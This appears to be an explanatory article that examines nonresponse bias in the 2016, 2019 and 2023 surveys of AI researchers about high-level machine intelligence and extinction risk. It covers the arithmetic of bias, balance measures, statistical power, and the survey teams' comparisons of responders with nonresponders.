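# Comparing responders and nonresponders in surveys of AI researchers

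## Why compare the researchers who answered with those who did not?

Since 2016, several teams have emailed thousands of AI researchers to ask when machines might match human abilities and what would follow for humanity. Most of the researchers never answer. Newspapers report the results as the views of AI researchers in general, which is fair only if those who answered think much like those who didn't. Some teams have checked whether the two groups are alike by comparing public facts about them, such as citation counts, employers and the year each person began a PhD.

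The figure most at stake is the probability that AI researchers give to an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI. It comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people. The survey asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among the 2,704 people who answered this question, the median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Some 58% of participants gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

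Those 2,778 people were 15% of the researchers whom the team's emails reached. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that the headlines simply said researchers gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. The same article quotes two invited researchers who did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If researchers who dislike that perspective refused in large numbers, those who answered would be more worried than researchers as a whole. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She guessed that such surveys attract junior people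 and people "keen to have their voices heard". Her reason, unlike Dietterich's, is not directly about AI risk, so nonresponse like hers would distort the risk figure only if busy, senior people see the risk differently from everyone else.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, is asked whether concerned people inflated the risk answers by taking part more often. Grace replies "Probably not", but also lists this kind of bias among the survey's limitations, as something hard to eliminate. Before the 2023 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had warned in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that researchers with strong views may be more likely to fill out a survey. Strong views can point either way. If enthusiasts and pessimists both answered more often than indifferent researchers, the published answers would be too spread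 out, but the median might hardly move. Critics suspect, more specifically, that worried researchers answered more often than unworried ones.

### Declining the survey and skipping a question

The sampling frame of a survey is the list of people invited to it. For 2023, the team collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 addresses failed, which left 18,459. The response rate, the share of those invited who answered, was 15% (2,778 of 18,459), or just under 14% if all 20,066 addresses are counted. Responders are the invited researchers who answered, and nonresponders are those who did not.

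Nonresponse bias is the gap between the responders' average answer and the average that everyone invited would have given. It can differ from one question to the next, so the same responders could be unrepresentative on human extinction but representative on when a robot will fold laundry. Mitchell also complained that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. Comparing responders with nonresponders cannot settle that complaint, because researchers who publish only at those conferences were not invited.

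People can fail to answer in two ways. They can decline the whole survey, which statisticians call unit nonresponse, or they can start it and skip a question, which is item nonresponse. (A participant who never saw a question has not skipped it. The 2023 team showed most questions only to a random subset of participants, to keep the survey short, and random assignment of this kind does not bias the answers.)

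Skipping was rare in 2023. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The software did not let anyone skip the question about HLMI's long-run effects. For the separate questions about human extinction, AI Impacts works through a deliberately pessimistic case in which the 5% who left early were the least worried participants, and another 5%, also the least worried, skipped the extinction question they saw. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

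The same exercise for people who declined the whole survey gives almost no reassurance, because 85% of the answers are missing instead of 10%. The mean for everyone invited would be a little over 1% if every nonresponder would have put 0% on the extremely bad outcome, and about 86% if they all would have put 100%. Both extremes are implausible, but the recorded answers alone can't rule them out.

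Very few nonresponders can have done what Dietterich did. Grace and colleagues count 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing, about 3% of the 15,681 who did not respond. According to AI Impacts, they could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. The other 15,189 never opened the survey. Some may have stayed away because they knew the questions from earlier years. Others may have had Mitchell's reason, or may never have noticed the email.

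### How a gap in opinion becomes bias

The size of the bias follows from simple arithmetic. Write r for the response rate, R for the responders' mean answer and N for the mean answer the nonresponders would have given. The mean for everyone invited weights each group by its size:

everyone's mean = r × R + (1 − r) × N

Subtracting this from R leaves the nonresponse bias:

**bias = (1 − response rate) × (responders' mean − nonresponders' mean)**

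The identity also applies to shares, because a share is the mean of yes-or-no answers scored as 1 or 0. In 2023, 38% of responders gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Suppose that only 28% of nonresponders would have done so. With a response rate of 15%, this 10-point gap would produce a bias of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points, so the share among everyone invited would be 29.5%.

The identity applies to shares but not directly to the headline number, which is a median. The median for everyone invited stays at 5% or more as long as at least half of them would give 5% or more. Among responders, 58% did. The overall share drops below half if fewer than about 49% of nonresponders would have given 5% or more. A gap of nine or ten points between responders and nonresponders, which is not huge, is therefore enough to pull the median under 5%. The median would not necessarily fall close to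 zero, because researchers who answer below 5% may well say 2% or 3%.

The identity shows that the response rate alone is a poor measure of bias. If responders and nonresponders hold the same average opinion, the bias is zero at any response rate. If they differ by 10 points, raising the response rate from 15% to 50% still leaves a bias of 5 points. AI Impacts defends the 15% rate as ordinary for a large expert survey. It cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26% and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers that got 4%. These comparisons are reasonable, but they bear only on the first factor in the identity, the share of people who did not respond, which is 0.96 at a 4% response rate and 0.74 at 26%. They don't measure the second factor, the gap in opinion.

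Worried researchers can be noticeably overrepresented even if they are only about one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else. For example, a team might invite 1,000 people, of whom 300 are worried about AI and 700 are not. If 60 of the worried people answer (20%) and 90 of the others do (about 13%), the overall response rate is 15%, as in 2023. Worried people then make up 40% of the responders, although they are only 30% of those invited.

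The survey teams tried to prevent such a difference. In 2016 the invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. In 2023 it described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team offered each participant $50 and sent at least four reminders. Recipients could still learn more, since the 2023 emails included links to past surveys and some of the authors' names and affiliations. Precautions like these plausibly reduce the difference, but we can't tell from them how much remains.

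### What the authors can look up

The survey team knows two of the three quantities in the identity, the response rate and the responders' mean. They don't know the nonresponders' mean and can't calculate it from the answers they have. An unobserved attitude is an opinion recorded only for those who answered, such as the probability someone gives to human extinction from AI.

Survey teams can collect observable traits, such as citation count or employer, that anyone can look up for responders and nonresponders alike. They search public profiles for a sample of the nonresponders and compare the results with those for the responders. If the two groups are similar on a trait, they are balanced on that trait. Mitchell's guess about junior people can be checked this way because career stage is on the public record. This method can't test the suspicion raised by Dietterich's refusal, at least not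 directly, because a researcher's web page seldom gives a probability of catastrophe. Balance on traits is therefore evidence about attitudes only to the extent that the traits and attitudes are correlated.

Three surveys have published such comparisons. The table gives the year each team began collecting answers. NIPS, now called NeurIPS, is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and ICML is the International Conference on Machine Learning. The other venues in the 2023 frame are the AI conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

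| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Nonresponders looked up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | Yes, a sample of 399 |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% (17% by another count) | Yes, a sample of 446 |
| 2023 | Authors in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% | Yes, a sample of 589 |

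The two rates for 2019 come from two reports of the same survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 524 answers out of 2,652 authors, and adds that the team wrote separately to the 352 people who had responded in 2016, of whom 84 replied. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) also reports 524 answers, but out of 3,030 people, a total that includes the 2016 group. If the 524 include the 84, then 440 of the 2,652 newly invited authors answered, which is again about 17%. The choice of total hardly matters for nonresponse bias, because the first factor in the identity is 0.80 with the 2022 report's total and 0.83 with the 2021 report's.

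Skipped questions complicate the 2019 survey more than the 2023 one. Zhang and colleagues excluded 214 of the 524 participants from their forecasts for not answering the forecasting questions. A technical error also left some questions out of some of the surveys, so some answers may be missing because participants were never asked.

The 2019 survey also gave newly invited participants a weaker definition of HLMI: machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. People from the 2016 survey were given the original definition. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in 2019, compared with 5% in 2016 and 2023.

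The three surveys are not independent checks on one another. The 2019 team followed the 2016 sampling frame and shared two members with the 2016 team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, and Katja Grace led both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. If worried researchers are more inclined to answer such invitations, all three surveys could be biased in the same direction, and comparing their results would not reveal the bias.

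## How is the comparison made, and how is a difference measured?

The comparison starts with the invitation list, on which the team marks who answered. In 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed private links to the survey and could afterwards separate responders from nonresponders. The team also has to decide whether to count people who open the survey but answer nothing as responders, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues did not count them. For 2016, they compare 406 responders with nonresponders but report only 352 responses, so the 406 may include people who opened the survey and gave up.

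Looking up every nonresponder would take too long (about 2,600 hours for the 15,681 in 2023, at ten minutes each), so each team drew a random sample of a few hundred. The 2019 team compared its sample with all 524 responders, while the 2023 team also sampled the responders and looked up 369 of them. The nonresponder sample has to be random because a team that picked people who were easy to find would end up with unusually prominent nonresponders.

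A coder then searches for each person and fills in a row of a spreadsheet. In 2016 the sources were academic websites, LinkedIn profiles and Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers that shows citation counts for authors who have set up a profile. The 2023 team describes its entries as "best guesses" from public data. The coder should search for responders and nonresponders in the same way, even though participants also answered some demographic questions. If the coder used those answers for the responders, an apparent difference between the groups might only reflect the difference between questionnaires and web pages.

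Coders should not know who responded, because many entries need judgement. A coder who expects nonresponders to be senior might accept a famous namesake's profile as a nonresponder's, but keep searching if the person had responded. The team can easily prevent this by mixing the two samples into one list and hiding the response column until the coders finish. A second coder can also repeat some of the rows to measure how often the two agree. The published descriptions of the three lookups are brief and mention neither precaution.

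### What each trait stands for, and how it errs

Citation counts are a proxy for prominence, and partly for age, because papers keep collecting citations for years. The counts are extremely skewed. The mean for the 2016 responders was about 2,740, but the mean of the natural logarithms was 5.9, which corresponds to about 365 citations. A single researcher with 200,000 citations raises the mean of a 400-person sample by 500. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of such outliers. A difference of 0.5 between two groups' mean logarithms means that the typical count in one group is about 1.65 times the typical count in the other.

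The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. One famous paper can raise it by at most one point, so it is less skewed than a citation count. It still favours older researchers, because it can only grow as citations accumulate.

The date of the lookup matters for both measures. The 2016 team collected citation counts in February 2017, more than seven months after the survey closed. Such a delay has little effect on the comparison if the team looks up both groups at the same time. If it looked up the responders immediately and the nonresponders half a year later, the nonresponders would seem more cited than they were, because they would have had longer to gather citations.

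Shared names cause a different kind of error. A Google Scholar profile can include papers by someone else with the same name, and a coder searching for a common name may pick the wrong person. These mistakes probably inflate counts, since prominent people are easier to find. They are also likely to be more frequent for researchers with common Chinese names, so they could distort comparisons between regions.

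Years since starting a PhD serve as a proxy for career stage. The 2019 team instead recorded the year of the undergraduate degree and whether the person was still enrolled in a PhD. Neither date works for everyone, because some researchers never did a PhD, others worked for years before starting one, and many leave dates off their web pages.

Employer type, academic or industrial, is also hard to code. Zhang and colleagues note that one person can work in both, and in their 2019 data the two shares add up to 115% of responders, so at least 15% held dual posts. A team that assigns each person to only one category will get different shares from the same people than a team that allows both. Researchers also change jobs. A doctoral student who published in 2022 may have joined a company by October 2023, and the coder will record whichever job the web page shows. A move can also cause nonresponse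 if the invitation goes to a university address that still accepts mail but that nobody reads. Some of any shortfall in industry researchers among responders could therefore come from outdated addresses rather than unwillingness to answer.

Region can mean where someone studied as an undergraduate or where they work now, and the two differ greatly for AI researchers. Among the 2019 responders, 39% had studied in Asia but only 12% worked there. The 2016 team used undergraduate institution as a proxy for country of origin, which Zhang and colleagues warn can misclassify up to 20% of people. The 2023 comparison refers to "people in Asia", which seems to mean where they are now, but the same paper breaks down opinions by region of undergraduate study. Anyone who combines that comparison with the breakdown of opinions has to assume that "Asia" covers roughly the same people in both.

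Survey teams usually guess gender from a first name, a photograph or the pronouns on a web page. Many Chinese names don't indicate gender when written in Latin letters. The number of women is also small. If 10% of 369 responders are women, that is 37 people, and four wrong guesses could change the count by more than a tenth.

Such random errors usually make the groups look more alike than they are, so they can hide a real difference. For example, if coders misclassify 20% of Asian people as non-Asian and 20% of non-Asian people as Asian in both groups, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as a gap of 6. Errors that are more common in one group are worse, because they can shift the result in either direction.

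### Researchers without a public profile

Some people have no Google Scholar profile, online CV or LinkedIn page. They don't bias the comparison if they are equally common in both groups and much like everyone else. In 2016 they were somewhat more common among nonresponders. The team couldn't determine the undergraduate region of 12.5% of nonresponders and 8.4% of responders, or the gender of 5.8% of nonresponders and 2.7% of responders.

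Researchers without a profile are plausibly more junior than average, or have left research. If so, leaving them out makes the nonresponders seem more prominent than they are. Suppose that, in both groups, researchers with a profile average 500 citations and those without one average 50, and that 10% of responders and 20% of nonresponders have no profile. A coder who averages the available numbers gets 500 for each group, so the groups appear equally cited. The true averages are 455 for responders and 410 for nonresponders.

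The teams handled missing data differently. The 2016 team ignored missing values when averaging citations and seniority, but kept "NA" as a separate category for region and gender. This lowers the share of every known category, and lowers it more among nonresponders. In 2019, citation data were missing for 17% of people and the year of the undergraduate degree for 21%. Zhang and colleagues included markers for missing values in one of their analyses. These markers can show whether people with missing data respond less often, but can't recover the missing values. A simple check would be to fill the gaps with very low values, then with very high ones, and see whether the comparison changes.

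### Expressing the difference

The 2016 team used t-tests to compare citations and years in the field, and tests of proportions to compare region and gender. Both are significance tests, which yield a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if the two populations were identical. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

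Comparing more traits produces more false alarms. The 2019 comparison has 19 rows, so at the 0.05 level about one would look significant even if responders and nonresponders did not differ at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore applied Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/19, the next below 0.05/18, and so on until one fails. This helps a team avoid reporting differences that don't exist, but it is less clearly the cautious choice when checking for bias, because it also makes it easier to report that the groups are balanced. In 2019 the responders had finished their undergraduate degrees 1.33 years later on average than the nonresponders, with a standard error of 0.47 years. That gap has a p-value of about 0.005 before the correction but is not significant after it.

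A p-value also depends on both the size of the gap and the size of the sample. A trivial difference would be significant with 50,000 people in each group, while a large one might not be with 50. Medical statisticians met this problem when comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not. *Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* notes that groups can appear better balanced under a significance test merely because the sample has shrunk.

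The usual alternative is the standardised difference, which Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, recommends partly because sample size does not influence it. With responders and nonresponders in place of treated and untreated patients, it is:

**standardised difference = (responders' mean − nonresponders' mean) / √((responders' variance + nonresponders' variance) / 2)**

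For a share p, the variance is p × (1 − p). If women are 10% of one group and 15% of the other, the standardised difference is 0.05 / 0.33, or about 0.15. The same five-point gap between 40% and 45% gives only 0.10, because shares closer to 50% have a larger variance. The measure puts citations, career length and gender on one scale. When a paper reports only a t-statistic, multiplying it by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, gives the approximate standardised difference.

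Many researchers treat a standardized difference below 0.1 as negligible. Austin notes that there is no consensus on this threshold, and that the acceptable imbalance probably depends on how strongly the trait predicts the outcome. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, a 2026 comparison of three ways to identify breast cancer patients, still set 0.10 as its limit in advance. At 0.1, two bell-shaped distributions overlap almost completely, and the average member of the higher group exceeds 54% of the lower group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For a survey of AI researchers, 0.1 is a reasonable warning level, but a smaller gap on a trait closely tied to views about AI could matter more than a larger gap on an irrelevant one.

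The 2023 team mostly used ratios. A ratio of shares is a group's share among responders divided by its share among nonresponders. A relative response rate is the group's response rate divided by the overall response rate. They sound alike but are different numbers, as an invented survey of 1,000 people shows:

| | Answered | Did not answer | Invited | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 40 | 320 | 360 | 11% |
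| Academia | 160 | 480 | 640 | 25% |
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

Industry researchers make up 20% of the responders and 40% of the nonresponders, so the ratio of shares is 0.50. They responded at a rate of 11.1%, compared with 20% overall, so their relative response rate is 0.56, not 0.50. They were 0.44 times as likely to respond as academics. All three ratios are correct, but confusing them would overstate or understate the imbalance.

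Writing q for the ratio of shares and r for the overall response rate, the conversion is:

**relative response rate = q / (r × q + 1 − r)**

When few people respond, the denominator is close to 1 and the two measures are nearly equal. A ratio of shares of 0.50 becomes a relative response rate of 0.54 at the 2023 response rate of 15%, but 0.71 at a response rate of 60%. The 2023 paper uses both measures in a single paragraph. This does limited harm at 15%, but the figures still need to be converted to one measure before the traits are ranked by the size of the difference.

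Ratios also don't show how large a group is. A ratio of 0.50 could mean that a group's share fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and only the larger fall could change the survey's overall results much.

All of these measures take one trait at a time, although the traits overlap. PhD students have few citations and nearly all work at universities, so a higher response rate among students would show up as separate differences in career stage, citations and workplace. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a regression, which estimates how each trait relates to responding while holding the others constant. A regression can help explain who responds, but it is less useful for deciding whether the responders are typical, because a group with too many junior people is unrepresentative whatever the cause. It can also hardly separate the effects of citations and the h-index, because the two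 are so closely related.

The regression covers 970 people, of whom 54% responded, compared with at most 20% of everyone invited. The rate is higher in the regression because the team included every responder but only a sample of the nonresponders. The coefficients therefore describe changes in the dataset's response rate, not the survey's. They also appear to be per standard deviation of each trait, since the regression's intercept equals 54%. A logistic regression would have avoided the sampling problem, because odds ratios do not depend on how many nonresponders a team samples.

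### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A comparison can miss a real gap because the samples are too small. For two independent samples from populations with no true gap, Austin gives the variance of the standardised difference as (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂). For the 369 responders and 589 nonresponders of 2023, the variance is 958 / 217,341, or about 0.0044, and the standard error is its square root, 0.066.

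A measured gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 0.13. If the true gap is also 0.13, the measured gap will fall below that threshold about half the time. The comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.19, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. For a true gap of 0.1, the level at which many statisticians start to worry, the chance is only about one in three.

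The other two comparisons were about as sensitive, as the same calculation shows:

| Survey | Responders | Nonresponders | Standard error | Gap found 80% of the time | Chance of finding a true gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 406 | 399 | 0.070 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 2019 | 524 | 446 | 0.064 | 0.18 | 34% |
| 2023 | 369 | 589 | 0.066 | 0.19 | 33% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they assume complete data and no correction for multiple comparisons. If 17% of people lacked citation counts in 2023, as in 2019, the 0.19 would rise to 0.20. The formula is for continuous traits, but it approximates shares fairly well. A standardised gap of 0.19 is about nine percentage points for a trait that half the researchers have, and five to six points for one that a tenth have.

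Showing that two groups are alike requires an equivalence test. The team first chooses a margin that it considers negligible, such as 0.1, and then tests whether the data rule out a true gap at least that large. The data rule it out if the 90% confidence interval around the measured gap lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. For the 2023 samples, the interval extends about 0.11 (1.645 × 0.066) on either side of the measured gap, so the comparison could not have shown that the true gap was under 0.1 even if responders and nonresponders had come out exactly equal on a trait.

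With a looser margin of 0.2, the 2023 samples could pass the test if the measured gap was below about 0.09. To have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.1 when there is no true gap, a team would need to look up about 1,700 people in each group. The 2023 survey had enough responders and nonresponders for that, but at ten minutes a person, the search would take roughly 570 hours.

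## What did the 2016 and 2019 surveys find?

In both surveys, responders had fewer citations and shorter careers than nonresponders. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups differed less in where they had studied, except among 2016 responders who were contacted again in 2019. In that group, people who had studied in Asia were less than half as likely to reply as the others.

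### Citations, seniority, gender and region in 2016

The first three columns of figures come from Grace and colleagues. The last column gives each gap as a standardised difference, which is negative where the responders had the lower figure.

| Trait | 406 responders | 399 nonresponders | p-value | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,740 | 4,528 | 0.011 | −0.18 |
| Mean log citations | 5.9 | 6.4 | 0.0015 | −0.22 |
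| Mean years since starting PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 | −0.28 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 | −0.17 |
| Men | 91.9% | 84.2% | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| Gender unknown | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.048 | −0.15 |
| Studied in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Studied in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 | +0.08 |
| Studied in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| Studied in the Middle East | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.72 | +0.03 |
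| Studied elsewhere | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.00 | +0.02 |
| Region unknown | 8.4% | 12.5% | 0.07 | −0.13 |

Nonresponders had 65% more citations on average. The gap was about the same on a log scale, where the typical nonresponder had about 600 citations and the typical responder about 365. The log scale reduces the influence of a few famous people, who could have caused the gap in the raw averages because the t-statistic implies a standard deviation of around 10,000 citations.

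The clearest difference in the table is in seniority. Nonresponders had started their PhDs an average of 2.5 years earlier than responders (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 3.7 years). If career lengths followed a bell curve in both groups, the average nonresponder would be more senior than about 61% of responders. This difference probably explains much of the citation gap.

The gender figures are based on few people, about 22 women among the responders and 40 among the nonresponders. Combined with the overall response rate of 21.5%, they imply that about 13% of the women invited answered. Even if every responder of unknown gender was a woman and every nonresponder of unknown gender was a man, women would still make up a smaller share of responders (8.1%) than of nonresponders (10.0%).

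These p-values do not account for the number of comparisons. If we apply Holm's method to all 12, the gaps in seniority, log citations and the share of men stay significant, but the gaps in raw citations and the share of women do not. The gap in the share of men is significant partly because more nonresponders than responders were of unknown gender.

Responders and nonresponders look similar by region when people of unknown region are included, but differ more when they are left out. Among people whose region the team could determine, 33% of responders and 39% of nonresponders had studied in Asia. The six-point gap has a standardised difference of 0.12 and a p-value of about 0.10. It could easily be chance, and since more nonresponders than responders had no known region, the true gap could be larger, smaller or reversed. It still deserves attention because region was the trait most closely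 tied to forecasts of when HLMI would arrive.

Grace and colleagues also report that 82% of responders worked in academia and 21% in industry. They give no such figures for nonresponders, so the 2016 data can't show whether academics were more willing to answer. The country counts, 43 for responders and 52 for everyone in the two samples, don't help much either, because a larger group will usually include more countries.

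### 352, 406 or 472 responders?

Grace and colleagues count 352 responses but compare 406 responders, and they do not explain the extra 54. These may be people who completed only part of the survey. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues reused the 2016 lookup to study who answered a second time, and their regression covers 472 people who had completed some part of the 2016 survey.

Gender is missing for 16% of those 472 people, or about 76, and for 11 of the 406 in the 2016 comparison. The difference of about 65 nearly matches the 66 extra people in the larger group. Region is missing for about 99 people in the larger group and 34 in the smaller, which is also a difference of about 65. The most likely explanation is that 472 people started the survey, the team looked up 406 of them, and 352 answered enough questions to count as respondents. The team needed a cutoff because each participant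 received only a random subset of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains.

The uncertainty has little effect on the comparison. Removing the extra 54 people would change nothing if they were like the other responders, and would widen every gap by about 15% (406/352) if they were like the nonresponders. In the second case, the seniority gap would grow from 2.5 years to 2.9.

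### Were the 2016 differences "small"?

Grace and colleagues call the differences in citation count, seniority, gender and country of origin "small". They say they cannot exclude bias from unmeasured variables, but "can rule out large bias due to the demographic variables we measured".

"Small" is a fair description of the size of these gaps. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, a standardised difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, and none of these gaps reaches 0.3. But the gaps in citations, seniority and gender all exceed 0.1, the usual warning level for imbalance. Because of sampling error, the true seniority gap could also be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.42.

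The bigger problem is that the main text omits the direction of the differences and the fact that several are statistically significant. Readers who skip the appendix would not learn that responders were more junior, less cited and more often male. The main text does mention that the responders included many highly cited researchers, but that could be true even if highly cited researchers answered less often than others.

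The claim about large bias also depends on whether opinions vary with these traits. Grace and colleagues report how the traits relate to forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, but not to the probability of an extremely bad outcome, so the claim is better supported for the arrival dates than for the risk figure.

The journal version of the paper repeats the passage on nonresponse word for word, with the same table, but its introduction makes a stronger claim about the sample. One preprint describes "a larger and more representative sample of AI experts than any study to date", which could be true even if the sample was far from perfect. In the journal, Grace and colleagues describe "a large, representative sample of AI experts", but the comparison of responders with nonresponders gives no new support for this claim. The journal version also acknowledges that authors at NIPS and ICML may not represent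 AI researchers outside machine learning, but this limitation comes from who was invited rather than from nonresponse.

### Students and academics answered more often in 2019

For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues compared 524 responders with 446 sampled nonresponders on several traits that the 2016 comparison lacked, including h-index, workplace and whether the person was still a PhD student. The table gives most of their published results, again with standardised differences added. Differences between shares are in percentage points, and some are a point off what you would get by subtracting the rounded shares in the table, because the team used unrounded figures.

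| Trait | Responders | Nonresponders | Difference (standard error) | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 | −5.26 (1.12)* | −0.33 |
| Mean log citations | 6.26 | 6.75 | −0.49 (0.12)* | −0.29 |
| Current PhD student | 33% | 20% | +12 (3)* | +0.28 |
| Works in academia | 80% | 68% | +12 (3)* | +0.28 |
| Works in industry | 35% | 36% | −1 (3) | −0.02 |
| Mean year of first degree | 2008.95 | 2007.62 | +1.33 (0.47) | +0.21 |
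| Men | 91% | 89% | +1 (2) | +0.04 |
| Studied in Asia | 39% | 43% | −4 (3) | −0.08 |
| Studied in Europe | 29% | 26% | +2 (3) | +0.05 |
| Studied in North America | 27% | 25% | +2 (3) | +0.05 |
| Works in Asia | 12% | 12% | under 1 (2) | 0.00 |
| Works in Europe | 33% | 28% | +5 (3) | +0.11 |
| Works in North America | 54% | 59% | −5 (3) | −0.10 |

*Significant after Holm's correction.

In 2019, the typical nonresponder had about 63% more citations than the typical responder, close to the 65% gap in 2016. The large gender gap did not recur. The shortfall of people who had studied in Asia was again about four points, and again not significant.

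In the 2019 survey, a third of the responders were PhD students, compared with a fifth of the nonresponders. With an overall response rate of 20%, this means about 29% of the students responded, compared with 17% of everyone else. Margaret Mitchell's guess that these surveys attract junior people was therefore right about 2019, and the seniority gap suggests it was right about 2016 too.

Responders were more likely than nonresponders to have an academic post, but almost the same share of each group worked in industry. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), which reports the immigration questions from the same survey, nonetheless describes responders as likelier to work in academia "rather than industry or another kind of workplace". It adds that such an academic skew appears to be common in surveys of AI talent. Among responders, 20% had no academic post, compared with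 32% of nonresponders. By the same arithmetic as for students, about 13% of researchers without an academic post answered, compared with 22% of those with one.

Both things can be true because some people held both kinds of post. At least 15% of responders did, but possibly as few as 4% of nonresponders. Students who also worked at companies could explain part of this difference. Responders may also have had more detailed web pages, which would make a second job easier to find. In either case, the 2019 data suggest that researchers who worked only in industry were reluctant to answer, but do not show this for industry researchers as a whole.

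The team probably swapped the labels on two rows that the table above omits, which show how many people did their PhDs in Europe and in North America. As published, 53% of responders and 59% of nonresponders had done their PhDs in Europe, and 33% and 28% in North America. The figures for where people worked are almost exactly the reverse, with 54% and 59% in North America and 33% and 28% in Europe. It would be odd for most of these researchers to have done their PhDs in Europe when only about a quarter had taken their first degrees there and most worked in North America. If the labels were swapped, people with European PhDs answered slightly more often than people with North American ones, which matches the pattern for place of work. None of these gaps is significant after the correction.

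### What changes when the traits are combined

In the main text of their papers, Zhang and colleagues mention only two of the four significant differences, the lower h-indexes and the larger share of academics. These are the two that remained significant in their regression (the coefficients are apparently per standard deviation):

| Trait | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|
| h-index | −0.083 (0.026) |
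| Works in academia | +0.069 (0.017) |
| Current PhD student | +0.033 (0.019) |
| Log citations | +0.022 (0.028) |
| Studied in Asia | −0.037 (0.020) |
| Male | +0.022 (0.016) |

A researcher whose h-index was one standard deviation higher was 8.3 percentage points less likely to be a responder in this dataset, where 54% of people were responders. The academic coefficient is almost the same as it would be without the other traits (0.068), so academics' higher response rate isn't just a side effect of students answering more often. The student coefficient would be about 0.07 on its own but falls by more than half when the other traits are included, so much of the students' higher response rate overlaps with their low h-indexes and university jobs.

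Citations no longer seem to predict who responded, but only because the regression also includes the h-index. The traits jointly predict response (F = 4.196, p < 0.001), but with 18 predictors and 970 people, an F-statistic of that size implies that they account for only about 7% of the variation. Most of the difference between responders and nonresponders came from other factors, which could have been harmless, such as a busy week or a full inbox, or could have included attitudes to AI.

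### The basis for "no concerning levels of response bias"

After describing these differences, Zhang and colleagues write that they "did not see evidence of concerning levels of response bias". They don't define a concerning level or estimate how much the differences could have changed any answer. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude the same in nearly the same words, but this isn't independent confirmation, because they analysed the same 524 people and their paper shares most of its authors with the other two.

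The only support that follows is Zhang and colleagues' statement that their survey had more respondents, a higher response rate and more global coverage than the other surveys of AI researchers they reviewed. None of these is a measure of how responders differ from nonresponders. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, and a higher response rate helps only with the first factor in the bias identity. The claim about response rates also doesn't hold for the 2016 survey, which they cite throughout. Its rate was 21.5%, compared with 20% or 17% in 2019, depending on the count.

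The verdict could still be right. The measured gaps are at most a third of a standard deviation, and neither citations nor academic employment significantly predicted when responders expected HLMI, which is better evidence than the team's comparison with other surveys. But that evidence only concerns dates, and the survey also included questions about military work, immigration and the long-run effects of AI. A more accurate summary would be that responders were clearly more junior and more academic than nonresponders, and that the effect on most answers is unknown.

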